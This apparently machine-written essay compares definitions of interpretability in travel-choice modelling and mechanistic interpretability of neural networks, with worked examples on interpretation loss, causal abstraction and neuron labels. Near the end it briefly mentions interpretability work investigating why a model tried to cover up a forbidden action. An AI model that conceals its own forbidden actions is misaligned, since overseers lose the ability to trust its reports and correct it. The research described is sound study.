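Choice modellers who use the second meaning of interpretability judge a model by how closely it matches people's behaviour, not by whether anyone can predict what it will do. By this standard, a five-line formula is less interpretable than a huge network if the formula's choice probabilities are further from people's actual ones.

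### Interpretation loss

Wang, Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a number. For a choice between two options, such as driving to work or not, they define a model's interpretation loss as

L(s) = E[(s\*(x) − s(x))²].

E stands for the average over the population, and a perfect model has a loss of zero. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so an error of 0.10 about one person adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.05 about four people. The average also depends on who is in the population, so a model can be badly wrong about rare circumstances, such as a fare that hardly anyone has paid, and still have a low loss.

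In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, Wang, Wang and colleagues call the measure "function approximation loss" and present it as a metric for "interpretation quality". The newer name describes the calculation more plainly, because no term in the formula represents a person reading or understanding the model.

Suppose three commuters drive with true probabilities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, and two invented models estimate those probabilities.

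| | Commuter A | Commuter B | Commuter C | Interpretation loss | Wrong yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 30% |
| Cautious model | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0017 | 30% |
| Overconfident model | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 30% |

The cautious model's loss is (0.05² + 0 + 0.05²)/3, and the overconfident model's is (0.19² + 0 + 0.19²)/3, about 14 times as high. Yet both models predict that A will drive and C will not, and both treat B as a toss-up. Over many days, both would be wrong as often as someone who knew the true probabilities.

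The difference would matter to a planner. Suppose the commuters differ only in what driving costs them, which is £2 for A, £5 for B and £8 for C. Reversing the softmax formula gives the gap in utility between driving and not driving, ln(s/(1 − s)). With the true probabilities, this gap falls from 1.39 for A to −1.39 for C, or by 0.46 per pound. It falls by 0.37 per pound in the cautious model and by 1.53 in the overconfident one. If the city introduces a £1 charge for driving, B's true probability of driving drops from 0.50 to 0.39. The cautious model predicts 0.41 and the overconfident model predicts 0.18, so a planner who relied on the overconfident model would expect far too many people to stop driving.

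### A function instead of a set of weights

Wang, Wang and colleagues used a network with about 50,000 weights, but their case for interpreting the function s instead of the weights applies even to a small network. If someone swaps two units in a hidden layer, with their connections, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 such orderings. Each unit only replaces negative numbers with zero, so doubling everything that feeds into a unit and halving everything that leads out of it also leaves the output unchanged. A weight of 0.3 could just as well have been 0.6, so we can't learn anything about commuters from its value. All these networks compute the same s, so s is a better thing to interpret than the weights.

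Elasticities and values of time come from the slope of s, as in the logit model. The expected market share of drivers is the average of s over the sample, which in the example is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20)/3 = 0.50. Both models also give 0.50 because their errors cancel out, so a correct market share is weak evidence that a model is close to s\*. A low loss doesn't guarantee believable elasticities either, because a curve can stay close to the true one while wobbling around it.

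### Ranking models without knowing the truth

A survey records whether each person drove (y = 1) or did not (y = 0). These choices are enough to rank models by interpretation loss, even though the survey does not reveal s\*.

The proof begins by splitting the model's error on a recorded choice into two parts:

y − s = (y − s\*) + (s\* − s).

Squaring both sides gives

(y − s)² = (y − s\*)² + (s\* − s)² + 2(y − s\*)(s\* − s).

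Now consider all the people in the same circumstances x. For them s\* − s is a fixed number, and y − s\* averages zero because s\* is the true probability that y equals 1. The last term therefore vanishes on average. The first term averages s\*(1 − s\*), the variance of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability s\*. Averaging over everyone gives

E[(y − s)²] = E[(s\* − s)²] + E[s\*(1 − s\*)].

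The left-hand side is the average squared prediction error, or Brier score, which anyone can estimate from held-out choices. The right-hand side is the interpretation loss plus a noise term, which is the same for every model because it depends only on the commuters. A model with a lower squared error than another therefore also has a lower interpretation loss, by the same amount.

In the example, the noise term is (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/3 = 0.190. The expected squared error is 0.192 for the cautious model and 0.214 for the overconfident one. With about 200 held-out commuters, the difference between these errors would typically be twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. Distinguishing the cautious model from the truth by the same threshold would take about 1,500 commuters.

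Researchers still cannot calculate the loss itself from a survey, because they don't know the noise term. A squared error of 0.21 could come entirely from people's unpredictability, even if the model is perfect, or it could come mostly from the model's own errors. For the same reason, a lower error in one city than in another does not show that the model is closer to the truth there.

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove a version of this identity in an appendix, as a step towards limiting the error from small samples. They do not use it to compare models on real data, where they say they cannot examine interpretation loss because s\* is unknown. Without s\*, they cannot measure the size of this loss, but they could still rank models by it.

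### Is this only accuracy?

The identity makes precise the worry that this definition turns interpretability into a kind of accuracy. Under this definition, the more interpretable of two models is the one that predicts new choices with the smaller squared error. Ordinary training already has much the same goal, since the average of −ln P is also lowest, in expectation, when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The Brier score uses only predictions and labels, and Lipton expected interpretability to provide something that such scores leave out.

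Defenders could answer that accuracy usually means the share of correct predictions, which Wang, Wang and colleagues measure separately through a prediction loss, the share of wrong predictions. The two invented models have the same prediction loss but very different interpretation losses. This shows that the two measures can differ, but it only separates one kind of accuracy from another.

A better reply is that closeness to s\* determines whether what an analyst learns from a model is true of people. When the planner asks how drivers would respond to a £1 charge, both models produce a clear prediction, but the overconfident model's is badly wrong. Interpretation loss penalises that kind of mistake. On this view, the loss measures how good an interpretation would be, assuming somebody can extract one. The 2021 abstract's phrase "interpretation quality" describes this better than the word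 "interpretability".

The reply works for planners but not for everyone. A sealed machine that returned the exact value of s\*(x) for any x would have zero interpretation loss, and a planner could work out every elasticity by changing an input slightly and querying it again. But a lawyer who needed to check how the machine reached a score could not do so, because it would return only scores.

The choice modellers Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020) also object, in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, that a network that mimics the true function still provides no theory of why people choose as they do. They want a definition of interpretability that reflects how useful a model is, so they do not require such a theory. They call a model interpretable if it gives credible answers to "what will happen if" and "but for" questions about particular groups of people. An answer is credible if it agrees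 with prior knowledge, for instance that a higher price never makes an option more popular.

Researchers can check credibility on real data, which reveals some absurd results that a low average loss could hide. But the overconfident model would pass because it correctly predicts that fewer people drive as the cost rises, even though it makes them more than three times as sensitive to cost as they really are. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that prior knowledge changes over time and between applications. Credibility is useful for rejecting models, but it does not replace a comparison with s\*.

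Even a model that matched s\* exactly might mislead a planner. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* notes that quantities taken from these models describe relationships in the observed data, not how related attributes adjust when someone intervenes. If a city raised parking charges, some households with two cars might sell one. A model that treats parking costs and car ownership as separate inputs would give the probability of driving for a household that kept both. To forecast the effect of the charge, the planner would also need to know how many households would sell a car.

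### Two reasons for missing the true curve

A fitted model can differ from s\* because no model of its type could match the truth, or because the analyst had too little data to find the best one. Wang, Wang and colleagues call these approximation error and estimation error. If s_F is the best function that a given type of model can represent, then

L(ŝ) = [L(ŝ) − L(s_F)] + L(s_F),

where ŝ is the fitted model. The part in brackets is the estimation error, which should shrink as the sample grows. L(s_F) is the approximation error, and no amount of data will reduce it.

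Suppose the true probability of cycling to work is 0.20 for a short trip, 0.80 for a medium one and 0.20 for a long one, because people walk short distances and drive long ones. In a logit model with a single weight on distance as its only input, the predicted probability of cycling can rise or fall with distance, but it can't do both. If the three trips are equally common and equally spaced, the model's best prediction is 0.40 for every trip. Its mean squared error against the true probabilities is then (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 0.08, and surveying more people cannot reduce it.

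A network can represent both the hump and a linear logit, so its approximation error is never larger than the logit's. The concern is estimation error, because a network with 50,000 weights might seem certain to fit the quirks of a small survey. This risk is traditionally measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a type of model can fit however they are labelled. Wang, Wang and colleagues put it at about three million for their network, which is more than the largest sample they used.

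They therefore use a different upper bound, which depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. It falls with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Analysts can also keep it down by penalising large weights during training. The bound explains how such a network can avoid overfitting, but it was far higher than the errors in simulations, so researchers cannot use it to decide how many people to survey.

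### Three simulated populations

Wang, Wang and colleagues simulated people's choices, setting the true probabilities themselves, to see how much data a network needs in practice. They fitted both a network with five layers of 100 units and a logit model that was linear in its inputs. Samples ranged from 100 to 1,000,000 people, with 20 or 50 inputs per person.

| What determines the true utility | Linear logit | Network |
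|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of the inputs | Recovers the true curve and does slightly better than the network | Comes close to the lowest possible loss from about 10,000 people |
| The inputs and their squares | Settles on a wrong curve by about 1,000 people | Recovers the true curve with 100,000 to 1,000,000 people |
| The inputs, their squares and their products, with some inputs hidden from both models | Never reaches the lowest possible loss | Never reaches it either, but does better than the logit |

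Most surprisingly, the network needed roughly as much data as the logit for the linear population, even though it had about 2,000 times as many parameters and wasn't told that the true relationship was linear. When the population's true relationship included squared terms, the logit was too simple to benefit from more than about 1,000 people. The network did better even with fairly small samples, though it needed at least 100,000 people to trace the true curve.

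The comparison puts the logit at a disadvantage, because a competent modeller would probably plot the data, notice the curvature and add squared terms. With 20 inputs, the logit would then have about 40 weights and the right form for the second population, and it would presumably need far fewer than 100,000 people. Wang, Wang and colleagues respond that an analyst could feed the same squared terms to the network, and that their linear logit stands for handcrafted models in general. The simulation shows that a network with a lot of data can make up for a modeller's mistake about the form of utility, but not that networks beat carefully specified logits. In the 2021 version, Wang, Wang and colleagues added mixed logit models, in which the weights vary between people, and the network also outperformed those in most of the experiments.

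In the third population, the researchers removed five of the 20 inputs, or 20 of the 50, before fitting either model. Neural networks are known as universal approximators because a large enough network can match almost any function, but only a function of the inputs it receives. The network still learned the bell-shaped relationship between the observed inputs and the choices once it had data from 10,000 to 100,000 people.

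Missing inputs also limit what an analyst can learn from held-out data. Suppose half the commuters at a certain distance live near a bus stop and drive with probability 0.1, while the other half drive with probability 0.9. If the survey does not record bus stops, the best model predicts 0.5 for everyone. Measured against the full truth, its interpretation loss is 0.16 and the noise term is 0.09, so its expected squared error is 0.25. If every commuter instead drove with probability 0.5, the loss would be zero and the noise term 0.25, giving the same squared error. An analyst with only the survey could not tell these two situations apart. The "true" function therefore depends on which facts about people count as part of their circumstances.

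Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the network is more interpretable than the logit unless the modeller fully understands the choice and the sample has fewer than about 10,000 people. The network starts to do better at roughly that size, but recovering the true curve can take ten to a hundred times as many people. Many questionnaire surveys have fewer than 10,000 respondents.

### A test on American travel data

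The researchers also fitted both models to the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, which covers about 780,000 trips across the United States. They held out a tenth of the trips for testing and predicted how people travelled and why. The logit predicted better when trained on about 1,000 trips, and the network did better with more than 10,000. The logit stopped improving at about 1,000 trips, while the network was still improving at 500,000.

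Both models predicted more driving as trips got longer, but the logit's curve was nearly straight, while the network's levelled off. Wang, Wang and colleagues find the network's curve intuitive because people are less likely to change their behaviour when a trip is already long. This makes the curve plausible but does not show that it is faithful to real travellers. The 2019 version of the paper scored predictions on this survey only as right or wrong. Squared errors on the held-out trips would have shown which model had the lower interpretation loss.

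### Recovering the true weights

Other choice modellers judge a model by its weights. *Let Me Not Lie* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, 2018) defines interpretability as a model's ability to recover the true weights in the part of the utility that the analyst wrote down. Its *L-MNL* model keeps that part separate from the network's part. A later version instead requires the weights to have a measurable uncertainty and an understandable link to their variables, but it still tests the model on artificial data with known weights.

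In that test, simulated people chose between two options. One variable, which behaves like a price, had a true weight of −1, and another had a weight of 0.5. The product of two other variables also affected utility, but the plain logit model left it out. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 choices, tested it on 200 more and repeated the procedure 100 times.

| Model | Correct on new choices | Average error in the price weight | Average error in the ratio of the two weights |
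|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 77% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Plain logit | 66% | 26.7% | 15.5% |
| Logit plus network, same inputs in both | 75% | 60% | 460% |
| *L-MNL*, separate inputs for each part | 76% | 7.1% | 11.3% |

*L-MNL* did almost as well as a logit that was given the correct formula. The plain logit got the individual weights wrong but their ratio roughly right. Its estimate of the value of time may still be useful to planners, because that value is a ratio of two weights.

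The hybrid model with shared inputs shows how far this criterion can diverge from interpretation loss. It predicted new choices much better than the plain logit and assigned them higher probabilities, which suggests that its probability function was closer to the true one. But its weights were the worst in the table. When price enters both parts of the utility, the data cannot determine how to divide its effect between them. Adding 2 to the price weight and subtracting twice the price from the network's output leaves every choice probability unchanged.

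*L-MNL* avoids this problem by never giving the same variable to both parts. The weights then have a definite meaning, but only if the restriction holds for real people. Han and colleagues object that it rules out interactions between the two sets of variables. If income goes into the network and travel time into the handwritten part, the model cannot represent richer people caring more about time. They also argue that the analyst decides somewhat arbitrarily which variables go in which part, and that the network's part can still make unreasonable predictions in "what if" scenarios.

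The size of the network also affects how accurate the weights are. When Sifringer and colleagues tried networks with up to 5,000 hidden units, the weights were accurate with between about 10 and 100 units. Smaller networks missed some of the interaction, and much larger ones overfitted the training data and distorted the weights.

A network with no handwritten part has no such weights, so this criterion does not apply to it. Interpretation loss can be used with any model that produces probabilities, without assuming that behaviour has a true set of weights. In a simulation, the price weight is −1 because the researchers chose it, but among real commuters there may be no single price weight for a model to recover.

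### Recent tests with a known truth

Studies define recovery differently. *L-MNL* had to match the numerical values of the weights, whereas *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022) compares a network's utilities with the true ones. In a test with two types of simulated customer, the network's utilities closely tracked the true ones, with R² values of 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. However, when true utility rose by one point, the network's utility rose by 1.28 points in one comparison and 0.56 in the other. The paper treats this as successful recovery, but it would be a failure if the scale of the utilities had to be right.

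Later studies also use artificial data. *RUM-NN* (2025) adapts Sifringer and colleagues' method of generating it, and reports that a network designed to obey utility maximisation can recover the weights with either Gumbel or normal error terms. *Functional effects models* (2025) simulates choices between four options by people with different baseline preferences. All the models it compares recovered the true linear weights, including one designed to find non-linear effects. The paper describes a synthetic experiment as "the only true way" to assess the behavioural quality of such models. This is right for weights, since no survey records their true values, but too strong for probability functions, because held-out choices can show which of two models is closer to the truth.

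*Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty ranges contain the true marginal rates of substitution, the economic trade-offs that planners use, such as the value of time. The ranges from an ordinary fully connected network often missed the true value with 1,000 simulated choices and contained it more often with 10,000. A planner with a small survey could therefore get a wrong value of time with a misleading margin of error.

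These tests are most informative about behaviour when the simulated people differ from the model. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) models travellers who learn from experience. To check its estimation method, it generated 100 artificial data sets from the model and estimated the weights from each. Most estimates were close to the true values. This is good evidence that the method works, but not that real travellers learn this way, because the simulated travellers followed the model by construction.

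### People who follow other rules

In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) tested models on simulated people, who each chose between two options using one of five rules from decision science. Some rules add up weighted scores, much as a logit model does. In the ideal-point rule, people have a preferred level of each attribute, such as the size of a car. In the lexicographic semiorder, people rank the attributes and choose by the most important one on which the options differ noticeably, without trading attributes off against each other.

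The researchers fitted a logit model, a neural network and two other flexible models. One was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each attribute. The other was a Gaussian process, which predicts a choice from similar choices in the training data. The score they used penalises all four models equally if they have the same number of attributes, so the ranking depends only on the probabilities the models gave to new choices.

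No model was best for every rule. With 300 training choices, the additive model did best for the simplest weighted rule, the Gaussian process for the ideal-point rule and the network for the lexicographic one. The network's success suggests that it can approximate choice probabilities even for people who do not compare total utilities, but that does not mean it reveals their rule. Some rules were hard to learn from small samples. With 10 to 100 training choices, the best average score for the ideal-point rule was 2,056 (lower is better), compared with about 2,109 for always giving both options a probability of one half.

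In some of these simulations, when the researchers gave the options more attributes or made people less random, the models' errors against the true probabilities grew while their errors against the recorded choices shrank. Going by the identity, this is probably because the noise term falls as people become more predictable, and it can fall by more than the interpretation loss rises. A researcher who saw only the recorded choices could wrongly conclude that the models were getting closer to the true probabilities.

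Cao and colleagues also used real answers from 822 people, who each made 16 choices between energy policies with different costs and pollution levels. The researchers fitted separate models for each person using ten of the choices and tested them on the other six. The logit and the network both usually predicted five or six correctly. But 642 of the 822 logit models gave at least one probability of exactly 0 or 1, like the overconfident model in the commuting example, and the network had the better average score.

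The additive model did well in many of the simulations but came last on the real choices. These people may have followed rules that an additive model fits poorly, or ten choices may have been too few to fit its curves. Nobody can tell which from the data, because the rule each person used is unknown.

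## Third view: the network's own workings are known

In a study of commuters, "the true mechanism" can mean the way people decide how to travel, as it does for Wang, Mo and Zhao, or the way the network turns facts about a commuter into a probability. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation captures the network's "true reasoning process".

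Researchers can have either kind of knowledge without the other, as four models from the simulations and examples above illustrate.

| | Close to people's true choice probabilities | Far from them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know how the model works | A logit with squared terms, fitted to people whose utility has squared terms | A logit with one weight on distance, fitted to people who cycle only medium distances |
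| Researchers don't know how it works | A large network trained on a million simulated people | The same network trained on a hundred |

In the cycling example, anyone can see how the logit computes its output, but its single weight can't show that people prefer to cycle medium distances. The large network matches the true curve, but nobody can say what the fortieth unit in its third layer contributes.

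### An algorithm inside the network

For researchers in mechanistic interpretability, interpreting a network means finding the parts that cause its outputs and the steps by which they do so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic originally aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact to produce behaviour. This aim is close to Lipton's decomposability, but Lipton asked whether a model's parts make sense as they stand, whereas these researchers run experiments on a trained network to find out what its parts do.

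A network's owner has every weight and can calculate every intermediate number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, accept that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a model, but a list of weights doesn't help a person grasp the principles behind its behaviour. They compare the problem to the study of the mind, which scientists can approach through the brain's biochemistry, through outward behaviour, or through an algorithm at a level between the two. They want an algorithm of this intermediate kind for networks, one that people can understand and that faithfully simplifies the network, rather than a "just-so" story that merely fits its outputs.

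Neural network researchers have a great advantage over people who study commuters, brains or economies, because they can set any value inside a network exactly, run it again and see what changes.

### Swapping one value

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the basic test with a network that adds three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third. One possible account is that the network does the same and stores the first sum at a particular location, such as a group of units in its second layer. The test has four steps.

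1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the values at that location. According to the account, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the location with the recorded values before the later layers use it.
3. Work out what the account implies. The network should now add 9 to its own third number, giving 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare this with what the network outputs.

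An output of 12 supports the account but doesn't prove it. The location might instead hold the sum of the second and third numbers, which would also give 12 (1 + 11). Swapping in values from a less regular input, such as 4, 6 and 9, distinguishes the two possibilities.

| What the location holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
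| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 9 | 10 |
| Third number | 9 | 12 |
| First plus second | 12 | 13 |
| First plus third | 12 | 15 |
| Second plus third | 12 | 16 |
| All three | 15 | 19 |

An older method, the probe, trains a second model to read a quantity, such as the first sum, from the values at a location. But a probe can succeed even if later layers ignore that location, as happens in a small network that Geiger and colleagues construct. Swapping the values there would leave the output unchanged, which would show that the information there plays no part in the answer.

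The formal condition covers every possible swap. Write A for the proposed account, m for its middle value (the first sum), N for the network and L for the location. For two inputs a and a′, the account passes if

A[m ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a) for every pair a, a′.

The left side is the account's output for a when its middle value is replaced with the one it has for a′. The right side is the network's output after the matching swap. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs. If the equation holds for every pair, and a similar one holds for the place where the network stores the third number, the account is a causal abstraction of the network.

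Geiger and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 to a much wider range of interventions. Their condition is, in simplified notation,

τ(N_i) = A_ω(i),

where N_i is the state of the whole network after an intervention i, τ translates that state into the account's terms, and ω translates the intervention itself. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the account. Both routes must lead to the same place.

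This requires more than matching outputs. A network that first adds x and y gives the same answers as one that first adds y and z. An interpretation loss depends only on outputs, so it would be identical for the two networks, whereas swaps can distinguish them.

### The test on trained networks

Pîslar and colleagues tested the three-number problem on GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model from OpenAI, after training it to add numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They scored each account by the share of swaps in which the network's output matched the account's. Up to the fourth layer, the model stored the three numbers separately. By the eleventh, it stored only the total. In the layers between, every account with a partial sum matched the network's output in some swaps but not others. The account that used the sum of the first two numbers scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes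 text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second.

One account did match every swap in every layer, but it was only that the network holds the total of the three numbers and then outputs it, which leaves almost nothing to get wrong. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several accounts, so that the network could follow different steps for different inputs, and left some inputs unexplained. They found that the more inputs an account covered, the less often it matched the network. Even for this simple sum, "it adds the first two and then the third" was only roughly true.

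Geiger and colleagues were able to compare a network's mechanism with the mechanism behind its data. They used pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A known algorithm had labelled each pair by comparing the sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on the language model BERT labelled 88 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 46 per cent for a simpler kind of network. Using swaps, they found that the BERT network followed the algorithm's steps only partly, while the simpler network did not follow them. The more accurate network was therefore also closer to the process that generated the labels. The researchers could look for this match only because they had the algorithm. No one has such an algorithm for commuters, and different mental processes can lead to the same choices.

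### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual source for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Both terms were already in use, but many papers conflated them or didn't say which they were testing. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was dangerous. For example, a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning, which may be the worst outcome.

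Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model reached its answers.

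Jacovi and Goldberg want evidence of faithfulness even for models that are supposed to be interpretable by design. Many researchers had read the attention weights in language models, which control how much each word draws on the others, as a direct view of the model's reasoning, until experiments cast doubt on this interpretation.

An explanation that simplifies a model must depart from it somewhere, so critics can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness. The share of successful swaps in GPT-2 measures faithfulness by degree in this way.

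The only perfectly faithful account of a large network is the network itself, with all its weights, which is far too large for anyone to simulate. A shorter account is easier to follow but leaves more out.

### Too many accounts that pass

Even if an account of a network passes every test, an incompatible one may pass them all too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicting accounts in networks small enough to search thoroughly, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

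They began with a network trained to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network had two hidden layers of three units, and the researchers wanted to know which steps it used and where in the network each one happened.

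They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the units' actual values. There were 536 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. Next they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where swaps gave the right result every time. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations conflict with one another.

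As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped the larger circuits.

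This goes beyond the choice modellers' point that many sets of weights compute the same function. Here the weights are fixed and the researchers know all of them, but they still cannot say which description is right.

XOR may exaggerate the difficulty. It has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

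### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that having more than one valid account of a network does not matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Engineers who can predict and control a network using one account may not care that another would serve equally well. This is persuasive for an engineer who wants to stop an unwanted behaviour. It is less persuasive for the lawyer who wants to know the reason for a client's risk score and would have two incompatible reasons to choose from.

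Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in the experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a completely different one. They see more promise in combining several kinds of evidence or in stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to cover the whole network and justify any part it leaves out.

The translation between network and account also needs limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. A powerful enough translation can do the calculation itself, so a successful match reveals nothing about the network. Most researchers allow only linear translations, on the theory that networks store concepts linearly. Causal abstraction therefore depends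 on an assumption about how networks encode information, which the swap test alone cannot establish.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts the lack of uniqueness as an unavoidable drawback. On this view, an interpretation always belongs to a chosen level of detail, and one circuit can have a different correct interpretation at each level, just as a computer program can be described in machine code or in plain English. This removes some of the conflicts, but not those in the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that simplified the same behaviour in the same way.

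Rival circuits might also be copies of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits carried out identical functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, researchers would know what a calculation is but be unsure where it happens. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its own circuits were not interchangeable in function, and reports that circuit evidence changed with defensible analytic choices. The extent of the problem may depend on the question the model is asked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families, and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

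Researchers can at least rule out explanations that would have appeared whatever the network was doing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods have likewise produced sensible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

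### Readable neurons

An account of a network in terms of its individual neurons, the units in its hidden layers, would be easier to trust if each neuron had a recognisable role. For years most researchers thought few did. In 2023, one project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

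In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the 2023 project, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Roughly 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often grew out of one another. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

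Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. The second choice makes the definition depend on a human reader again. A researcher can test whether a swap produces the expected output, but whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one job depends on the reader's concepts.

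*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of a Gospel. It contributes the name "John" in both cases, though it seems to mix unrelated subjects if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to test their hypotheses, so their evidence is causal. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

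Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person may be unable to follow the whole network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the part of the model they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that an account of the model could leave out most neurons.

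It would still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models and counted the neurons that each had to keep for every token, a word or part of a word. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per label, a person would need nearly 800 hours to read the labels for one token in the largest model, before considering how the neurons affect one another. Such a model could come close to Lipton's decomposability but still be very far from simulatability.

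Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain a model completely. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned to describing models at other levels of abstraction and to urgent safety problems, such as why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action. To answer a question about one action, investigators need to find only the causes that made the difference.

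## Does behavioural realism count against simulatability?

Wang, Mo and Zhao chose closeness to true behaviour over simulatability because of behavioural realism, the requirement that a model of choice reflect how people really respond and not just fit the data at hand. They explain this in a few sentences, so the version of their argument below fills in the unstated steps.

1. Planners use demand models to foresee how people would respond to new prices and services, such as a fuel tax or a higher bus fare.
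2. A model can do this only if it is behaviourally realistic.
3. If interpretability means simulatability, a simpler model is always more interpretable. A model that gives the same answer for everyone (y = 0) would be the most interpretable of all.
4. Such a model ignores how people behave and has no practical use.
5. Simulatability is therefore a misleading standard for demand models, and closeness to the true behavioural mechanism is a better one.

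The third and fourth steps are close to the paper's wording. Wang, Mo and Zhao do not state the first two as premises, but they call behavioural realism important in demand modelling and give the fuel tax and the bus fare as uses for elasticities. They also call simulatability an intuitive definition and accept that several definitions can coexist. Their conclusion is about demand models, so a lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score could agree with it.

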